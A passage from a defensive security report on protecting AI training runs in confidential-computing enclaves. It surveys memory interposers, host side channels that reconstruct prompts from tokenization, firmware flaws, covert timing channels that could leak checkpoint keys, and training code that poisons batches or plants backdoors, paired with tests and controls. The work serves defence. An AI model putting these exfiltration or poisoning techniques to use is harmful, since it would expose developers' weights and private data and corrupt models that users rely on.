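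*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. A malicious provider already controls the kernel, so this requirement would not stop it. Fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off, so unexplained downtime is worth investigating, but a provider could also fit one before the customer starts using the server.

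Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the problem. Intel maintained that such attacks are out of scope in its announcement about the work of Chuang and colleagues. Intel (2025) also declined to issue a vulnerability number for the two DDR4 attacks. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but this wouldn't stop an interposer that only records. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on existing processors through an update.

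These replies conflict with one of the goals that Nertney and Mandakolathur list for NVIDIA, which is to protect against memory taps. The GPU can't do this for main memory, because only the CPU protects it. CPU enclaves also fail RAND's condition that an enclave for valuable weights must withstand physical attacks.

The remaining defence is to know where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the server is in a secure data centre and accepting only individual processors on an approved list. Intel says platform owners can identify the machines they control by the certificates those machines present during attestation. An approved list is practical for a long training run because the same servers stay in use for weeks. These measures do not help a developer who distrusts the data centre's own technicians.

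### Attacks on the CPU enclave through software

Several attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious host can record which parts of a TDX virtual machine's memory are being used. The host can't read that memory, but it can temporarily block pages and see when the virtual machine tries to use one. It can also use timing to detect which small pieces of memory are in the processor's cache.

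The researchers used these signals to spy on tokenization, the step that turns text into the numbers a model uses. The tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table, so where it reads depends on the words. The host reconstructed users' prompts from a single recording, with an average similarity of 91.5 percent for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3. The attack targets the CPU, where tokenization usually runs even if the model runs on a GPU.

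Training text could leak in the same way if the enclave tokenizes it during the run. Hornetz and colleagues did not test this, and a training set is vastly larger than a prompt. Developers can avoid the risk by tokenizing the text beforehand on a machine they trust, then encrypting the resulting token numbers. Software that only copies those numbers to a GPU doesn't need to look anything up by word. For text that must be tokenized in the enclave, Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and they consider its slowdown acceptable.

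They also recovered an AES key from software that used lookup tables for encryption. This attack should not threaten the staging buffers, because CUDA normally uses the processor's built-in AES instructions, which do not use lookup tables.

Attestation can't reveal this kind of spying, since the host uses ordinary management functions and changes nothing in the virtual machine. Intel leaves such side channels out of its threat model, so the developer has to deal with them.

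Another tenant might also attack the software that manages confidential virtual machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes two flaws in some versions of the TDX module, CVE-2025-27572 and CVE-2025-32467. The first could let a malicious virtual machine read the module's memory one bit at a time, and the second could also leak limited information. The key service should accept only versions of the module that Intel lists as corrected.

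Checking versions works only while the signing keys are secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The processor derives the keys that sign its attestation reports from this secret, so someone who has it could calculate the key for any firmware version and sign a report that falsely shows the latest update. Requiring a minimum version would no longer help, so developers should exclude Milan processors from runs with valuable weights.

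The paper also cites several other attacks on SEV-SNP, including StackWarp, which manipulates the processor's stack pointer, and Fabricked, which misconfigures the connections inside the processor. Because new attacks appear this often, a developer should review its list of accepted processors and firmware before every run and whenever AMD or Intel publishes a security notice.

### Readable data in GPU memory

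Weights, gradients and activations are readable inside a GPU's package. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that confidential mode controls which programs can read the GPU's memory but doesn't encrypt what is in it. Encrypting the memory would slow every access.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but says the Blackwell B100 encrypts its memory. Its researchers could not test this because no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time. The more recent CloakLM makes no exception for Blackwell. It is safer to assume that anyone who gets past the access control can read B200 or B300 memory.

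A physical attacker would have to open the package and probe it while the GPU is running, since a reset wipes the memory. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this on a confidential GPU.

The package always holds at least an eighth of the weights with full sharding across eight GPUs, and the whole model with plain data parallelism.

A flaw in the GPU's firmware is a more practical concern because it could let an attacker bypass the access control without touching the chip. Gu and colleagues found no way to do this, but they could not inspect the closed firmware.

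Attestation may not catch firmware with a known flaw, because an old version can match its own reference values and will then pass the check unless NVIDIA has withdrawn those values. The key service therefore needs its own minimum versions for the driver, the VBIOS and the other firmware, and someone has to raise them when NVIDIA announces a fix in a security bulletin. NVIDIA also recommends regular attestation, which would reveal an unexpected change of version.

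The driver is exposed in a different way. It runs inside the confidential virtual machine but reads shared memory that the host can alter, so a bug in how it handles that memory could give the host a way in. The developer can test this on a separate server with a dummy model:

1. Start a short run in confidential mode.
2. From the host, change some encrypted data in a staging buffer.
3. Confirm that the transfer fails and the run stops.
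4. Repeat the test with an old message in place of a new one.
5. Check that the error report contains no weights or training text.

Passing this test shows that the ordinary checks work. It can't rule out an undiscovered bug in the driver.

### Code inside the enclave

Encryption does not protect against a malicious or faulty training program, on either confidential or ordinary GPUs, because the program can read everything it needs for training. Besides the routes into the enclave listed earlier, an attacker could use an unreviewed code change.

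The program could send data over the network, so the virtual machine should block all connections except those to the other servers, the storage system and the key service. Other outputs are harder to close off because a training run has to save checkpoints and its operators need to see logs and error messages. A faulty program may accidentally leak part of a batch by printing it when it crashes.

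Malicious code can also signal through timing. In one test, Song and colleagues had a program on one GPU vary its transfers so that a program on another could read a message. The first program sent 20 bits per second almost without error. At that rate, copying 82 GB of weights would take about 1,000 years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds. If that key decrypts the checkpoints in the provider's storage, the attacker gets the whole model.

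Checkpoint keys therefore need more protection than the run's other secrets. One option is a second confidential virtual machine that encrypts and decrypts the checkpoints, so the training program never has the key. The program could still leak small pieces of text, but it couldn't expose the stored model in a few seconds.

Limits on logs help in the same way. Suppose the program reports its prediction error as a 32-bit number after every 14-second step. An attacker could hide a 256-bit key in eight of those numbers, which would take less than two minutes. If the program instead reports a value rounded to about 10 bits every 100 steps, the same key takes 26 reports, or about 10 hours. An attacker could still leak the key during a weeks-long run, so these limits only slow the leak and give other controls more time to work.

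The measurements described earlier let the key service refuse any image except the approved one. This is useful only if the image includes every library and setting, and the program downloads no code after the check. Ideally, two people build the image separately from the same source and get the same fingerprint. A match shows that nobody altered the image during the build, though both copies would contain any backdoor already in the source.

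Reviewers therefore have to read the code, and they can concentrate on the parts that handle data loading, gradients, logging and checkpoints. The developer can require a second person to approve any change. Reviewers may still miss a small, deliberate error in a large program. The finished model also needs checking, because it may have memorised private text that later users could extract.

The developer can test for accidental leaks by adding made-up records, such as unique names and numbers, to the data for a trial run, then searching the logs, error reports, network traffic and unencrypted files for those records. This catches leaks caused by careless code, but a malicious program could disguise the records before sending them.

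Sabotage is harder to notice because the program keeps running normally. A sabotaged program might add malicious examples to a few batches or change some gradients before the GPUs combine them. Checking the training files against a signed list of fingerprints reveals changes to the files, but not to what the program does with the data.

The developer can also repeat a random sample of training steps on a separate, trusted machine, starting from a saved checkpoint, and compare the resulting weights. GPUs can give slightly different results when they add numbers in a different order, so both runs need the same fixed settings, or the comparison has to allow for small differences. An attacker could hide small changes within that allowance. Both machines must run independently reviewed code, because the comparison would miss a backdoor that changed both results in the same way.

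*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) addresses the related problem of tracing a job's output back to the run that produced it. Such a record would help investigators after an attack, but it can't show that the original program was trustworthy.

### Tests and controls for each risk

| Risk | What the attacker gains | Access needed | Shown on confidential GPUs? | Test or control |
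|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and timing of encrypted transfers | Model shape, batch size and pace of the run | The host, or a tap on a link | In part, on one H100 | Compare recordings of runs with different secrets; fix message sizes |
| Contention with other devices | Activity patterns | A tenant on the same server | No, only on ordinary GPUs | Rent the whole server or separate the memory controllers |
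| Interposer on server memory | Attestation keys, and possibly the run's own keys | Physical access and control of the host | Yes: NVIDIA's attestation passed without protection | Accept only approved processors in known data centres |
| Host watches the enclave's memory use | Text that the enclave tokenizes | Host software | No, only on the CPU | Tokenize beforehand or use a tokenizer with fixed access patterns |
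| Flaws in CPU security firmware | Secrets in the TDX module, or AMD's signing keys | The host or another tenant | No, only on the CPU | Set minimum versions and exclude broken processors |
| Readable GPU memory | Part or all of the model | An opened GPU package | No | Control physical access to the servers |
| Flaws in GPU firmware or drivers | Possibly everything on the GPU | Host software | Only readable metadata and changeable pointers | Follow security bulletins, set minimum versions and run the tampering test |
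| Code that leaks secrets | Keys, text or weights | A way to change the program | Works on any GPU | Measure the image, block connections, isolate checkpoint keys and search outputs for made-up records |
| Code that poisons training | Influence over the model's behaviour | A way to change the program or data | Works on any GPU | Review changes, sign the list of data files and repeat sampled steps |
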